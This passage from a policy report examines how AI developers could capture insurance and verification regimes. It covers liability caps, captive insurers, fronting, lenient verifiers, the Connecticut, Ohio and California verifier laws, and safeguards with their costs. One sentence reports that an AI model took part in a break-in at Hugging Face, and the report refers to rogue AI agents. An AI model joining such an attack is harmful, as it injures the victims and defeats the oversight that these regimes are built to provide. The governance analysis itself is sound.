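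Officials also need the industry's knowledge. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June, points out that a government evaluator has to hire people who have worked for the leading developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Some of them will expect to return to those firms. Insurance adds to the problem by giving private companies part of the regulator's work. CSIS concedes that insurers are not accountable to voters and need not weigh any public interest beyond their own losses.

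### Where developers could bend the rules

A low liability cap is worth more to a developer than a lenient inspector, because the cap applies whatever the inspector finds. In 1851 Congress let shipowners limit what they owed to the value of the ship after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage, partly to help them compete with British owners. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its owner argued that this law limited its liability to about $92,000, the value of the recovered lifeboats and the fares. In 1916 it settled claims of about $16m for $664,000. Congress later added a minimum for deaths and injuries, but the law is still in force. In 2024 the owner of the *Dali*, the ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore, asked a court to limit its liability to about $44m. A cap for AI developers could also outlast the reasons for it. A $30bn cap would remove developer D's reason to take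 the $200m precaution.

Developers could also ask the regulator to accept policies from their own captives, which are insurers they own. US life insurers have moved obligations to captives in states with looser rules to make themselves look stronger than they are. In 2013 New York's insurance regulator counted $48bn of these deals among the insurers it examined. States compete to attract captives, so their officials have a reason to be lenient. A developer could also hide the arrangement behind an ordinary insurer, a practice known as fronting. For example, the insurer could sell the developer a $2bn policy and reinsure all of it with the developer's captive. The developer's certificate would name an independent insurer, but that insurer would lose money only if the captive failed to pay.

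Members who run their own pool may be slow to discipline its largest member. In the 1980s many savings institutions in Ohio insured their deposits through a private fund that they owned. State examiners had worried for years about dealings between the largest member, Home State Savings Bank, and a small Florida securities firm. The firm collapsed in March 1985, Home State's losses overwhelmed the fund, and the governor temporarily closed about 70 institutions. A pool of five AI developers could be just as unbalanced. If votes followed premiums, and the two large technology groups in the earlier example paid 60 percent of them, the groups would decide which safeguards the three start-ups had to adopt. If each member had one vote, the start-ups could outvote the groups on how much risk to take with a pool funded mostly by the groups.

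Until 2002, the US accounting profession wrote the standards for its own audits of public companies. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25m for auditing the energy company Enron and $27m for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave responsibility for these standards to a new board, on which accountants can hold at most two of the five seats. AIUC is in a similar position to the accountants before 2002, since it wrote the AIUC-1 standard and sells both certification and cover. An easy standard would sell more certificates, but the insurers behind AIUC's policies lose money if the standard is too lax, a restraint Andersen lacked.

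Developers may influence a standard without writing it. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal body would work with developers to write the methods for measuring dangerous abilities, using measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that a neutral statute resting on such methods would in effect be the industry's own regime.

Large companies may ask for stricter rules if the rules hurt their smaller rivals more. In 2021 the US House of Representatives voted to raise the minimum cover for trucks from $750,000 to $2m. A group of large trucking companies had campaigned for a higher minimum, while the main association of owner-drivers opposed one. The increase never became law. Many of the large companies already carried more than the minimum, so the change would have cost them little, though they may also have cared about crash victims. Khan describes audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up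 reaches when its models become powerful enough for the rules to apply, and insurance would add to the expense.

When a government sells reinsurance below cost, raising the price later is especially hard. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, when private insurers sold little flood cover. The program charged many owners of older buildings less than their risk justified. A 2012 law began to remove the discounts, but homeowners and estate agents protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed many of the increases. In 2017 it cancelled $16bn of the program's debt to the Treasury, leaving more than $20bn. The program has since moved to prices based on each property's risk, but the law limits most yearly increases to 18 percent. AI developers have far fewer votes than homeowners, but they have more money for lobbying and could threaten to move research abroad.

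### Verifiers or insurers

In 2026 the argument over regulatory capture centered on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI systems. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom turned a version by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters think private specialists understand the models better than officials do and can update safety standards faster.

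Weil objects that developers would normally choose and pay the verifiers. A verifier that earns $5m a year from a developer may lose that income if it fails the developer's model, but it loses nothing by passing a dangerous one unless somebody finds out. The developer can also look for the most lenient verifier, as bond issuers did with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies competed for the issuers' fees and rated many risky mortgage securities as safe. Weil thinks licensing verifiers would not solve the problem, because a government that could recognize a lenient verifier would have most of the expertise it needed to check the models itself.

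Weil would give the job to insurers, who could hire the same specialists or pay an independent firm to test the models. He cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, a US product-testing body that fire insurers backed from 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure, so they insist on honest tests. Developers face less of this pressure because the victims of a rogue AI agent may have no dealings with its developer. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

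CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license, whereas the rating agencies were "supervised by no one". It adds that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they verify or working for them. It also argues that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at risk, so verification would supplement the insurer's scrutiny.

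The comparison with rating agencies is less favorable to verifiers than CSIS suggests. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognized the main agencies since 1975, but Congress did not give it power to register and inspect them until 2006, which was too late to be a fair test of licensing. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), applicants submit their own policies on conflicts of interest, but the act contains no ban on shares or employment. Even under a strict ban, the verifier would still depend on the developer's fees.

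Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, provide better evidence. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

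The experiment supports Weil's diagnosis, but it also suggests that changing who selects and pays the auditor would be a cheaper remedy than insurance. For AI, Khan similarly proposes rotating auditors or having someone independent select them. She adds that with only about five leading developers, government employees could do the assessments themselves. However, nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way inspectors in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading, so rechecking would work better for specific tests than for a verifier's overall judgment.

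### What the verifier laws require

States have adopted weaker versions of the idea than the one Weil criticized. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. CSIS summarizes the Ohio bill, which was still in committee in early August.

| Measure | Who approves the verifiers | Rules on independence | What a favorable assessment does for the developer |
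|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100, a voluntary pilot | Consumer protection department, at most five | Applicants propose their own policies, and the department can remove a verifier that is not independent | Counts as evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Ohio HB 628, a bill | Attorney general | Staff may not own shares in or work for companies they verify | Creates a presumption that the developer is not liable |
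| California SB 813, voluntary | Government Operations Agency, with criteria due by January 2028 | The developer may pay a market fee that does not depend on the result | Is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it |
| California AB 1405, binding on auditors from 2029 | The same agency, through a public register | Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit | Gives no legal protection |

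Ohio's presumption comes closest to a liability shield. A victim whose injury fell within the verified risk would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or a material risk that the developer discovered later and concealed. If half the victims with good claims could not meet that standard, an insurer's expected payments on those claims would halve, and so would the premium savings from preventing the injuries. A presumption like Ohio's would therefore weaken the incentive that a duty to insure gives developers to prevent harm.

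Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. A developer can use a favorable assessment as evidence only when private parties sue over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the verifier examined. It loses that right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The state can remove a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes the kind of harm the assessment was meant to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. This penalizes leniency, but only after the harm has occurred.

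Under Connecticut's act, each applicant to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk for the department to approve, although CSIS says the state will set the safety outcomes and verifiers will work out the technical criteria. There can be up to five verifiers, so a developer could choose the one with the loosest definition. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after about 15 months, which is too short a time for rare accidents to expose a lenient verifier.

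The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes a version of the bill that would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. Fathom sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state-written standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change. Each verifier will now propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

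AB 1405 also became weaker. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit. It does prohibit audit firms from assigning people who worked on the audited system at the company in the previous year. Neither California law requires anyone to publish assessment results, which makes it hard for insurers or victims to notice a lenient verifier. Under Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law, evaluators would publish their reviews and state whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims.

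The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would make verification compulsory. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license the verifiers and receive $100m a year. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500m in annual revenue would have to hire a verifier within a year of enactment and again every six months, and give it unredacted documents. CAISI could order extra audits after a serious incident, and fines could reach $1m per violation per day. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years.

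The revenue threshold would protect small companies from Khan's tollbooth, but it would also exempt the open-weight developer in the earlier comparison, no matter how capable its model is. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the licensed verifiers.

### Whether insurers are harder to capture

Weil's argument for insurers depends on how much a lenient insurer would lose. Suppose an insurer covers D for $2bn at an 8 percent premium, or $160m a year. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, expected claims are $20m. Holding capital costs another $100m, which leaves $40m before expenses. The insurer asks to inspect agents that D is still testing. D refuses, and without the inspections the chance of an accident doubles to 2 percent.

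Giving way raises the insurer's expected claims by $20m a year, so unlike the verifier, it loses money. Ideally it would raise D's premium by $20m or cancel the policy. But if a rival offers to insure D at the old price without inspections, the insurer would lose the whole $40m by insisting on them and $20m by giving way. With only five possible clients, it might keep D and stop asking for inspections.

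A government backstop would make it cheaper for an insurer to be lenient with a developer. If the government paid 80 percent of the insurer's losses above $200m, as the US terrorism program does above an insurer's deductible, the insurer would bear only $560m of a $2bn claim. The extra risk would then cost it $5.6m a year instead of $20m. Private reinsurance would have a similar effect, except that reinsurers have their own reasons to check the developer.

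Companies with their own capital at risk also misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The insurance group AIG and the specialist bond insurer Ambac had guaranteed securities of the kind that the rating agencies overrated. AIG needed a government rescue, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Both had strong financial reasons to judge the securities accurately, but they seem to have relied too heavily on ratings and on models with the same optimistic assumptions. An insurer that accepts a verifier's report without testing it could make the same mistake. AIG sold its guarantees through a subsidiary that state insurance regulators did not supervise, which casts doubt on Trout's claim that the regulation of insurance is "more or less a solved problem".

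Weil acknowledges that having money at risk is necessary for good verification but not enough. He wants developers to keep bearing part of the loss and insurers to hold enough capital to pay the claims they accept. The mutual insurer that Trout prefers would remove rival insurers that might offer a developer an easier policy, but the developers would own the company that inspected them.

Weil and CSIS agree on more than their dispute suggests. Weil would let an insurer hire an independent verifier, and CSIS wants insurers to keep their own money at risk. The main remaining questions are who hires the verifier and whether a favorable report reduces what the developer owes. It seems best for the insurer to hire the verifier and for the report to have no effect on victims' claims. The developer could then still look for a lenient insurer, but it couldn't choose a lenient verifier to satisfy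 its current insurer.

### Who gains from each proposal

AIUC would gain customers if governments required insurance or adopted its standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a mandate would bind. These researchers brought expertise that few outsiders have, but their involvement also gave developers a part in proposing the structure of their own cover.

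Fathom funded the CSIS paper, as CSIS discloses. The paper recommends licensing verifiers and defends them against Weil's criticism, and its mistake about Connecticut's conflict-of-interest rules happens to favor Fathom's case. Fathom is a nonprofit, so it may gain influence more than income, but the verifiers would gain a new market. Weil lists no insurance company among his affiliations, but he has argued for stronger AI liability for years and his reputation is tied to it.

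Developers also have a stake in how governments choose verifiers. OpenAI's June proposal combines annual outside audits with a federal override of state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress might override the state laws years before the federal tests and standards exist. If it did, developers would have fewer rules to follow in the meantime, whatever OpenAI intended.

Evaluators may depend on a developer even when they do not want to please it. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The gift does not show that METR was lenient, but an evaluator that needs such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Computing for twenty investigations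 of that size a year would cost about $8m, a small sum for the industry to pay through a levy that developers could not withdraw.

### Safeguards and their costs

The table matches each weak point to a safeguard. The dollar figures use the report's earlier assumptions, including a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100bn accident.

| Weak point | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap set too low | Tie the cap to the assessed maximum loss and update it every year | Raising D's cap from $30bn to $100bn adds $700m a year in expected liability, which could stop some useful releases |
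| Captive accepted as compliance | Count only the part of the policy that outsiders finally bear | $1.5bn of outside cover at 8 percent costs $120m a year, if anyone will sell it |
| Pool run by its members | Give outsiders a majority on the board and bar members from voting on their own cases | Outside directors know less about the models and may decide more slowly |
| Standard written by sellers of certification | Have a public body approve the standard and let any qualified firm certify against it | Approval may lag behind new models, and companies have less reason to pay for writing standards |
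| Minimum cover that shuts out rivals | Open the pool to any developer that meets its safety conditions, and have the competition authority review each increase | Existing members take on the risk that a newcomer cannot pay its share |
| Public reinsurance sold below cost | Have an independent actuary publish the full price, and count any discount as government spending | The price may be badly wrong, so a careful developer could pay too much |
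| Developer chooses its verifier | Let the insurer or regulator assign the verifier and pay it from a levy | Each new verifier has to learn the developer's systems again |
| Insurer depends on a few clients or a backstop | Make the insurer keep a fixed share of every loss, with no public or private reimbursement | Each extra $100m it keeps costs about $10m a year in capital, which raises premiums |

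Some of these safeguards conflict. If insurers have to keep more of each loss, they will sell less cover, and developers will press harder for permission to use captives. The regulator could accept captives for a fixed period, provided the share of cover they may supply falls every year under a schedule in the statute. Developers would then have to persuade the legislature, in public, to change the schedule.

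A 12-month ban on joining a company after auditing it, like the one California dropped, would make auditors less likely to be lenient in the hope of a job, but it would also make auditing less attractive to the few people who can do it well. An engineer who could earn $600,000 at a developer but earned $250,000 as an auditor would lose $350,000 by waiting a year. The levy could cover part of that loss, and covering half of it for ten departing auditors a year would cost $1.75m.
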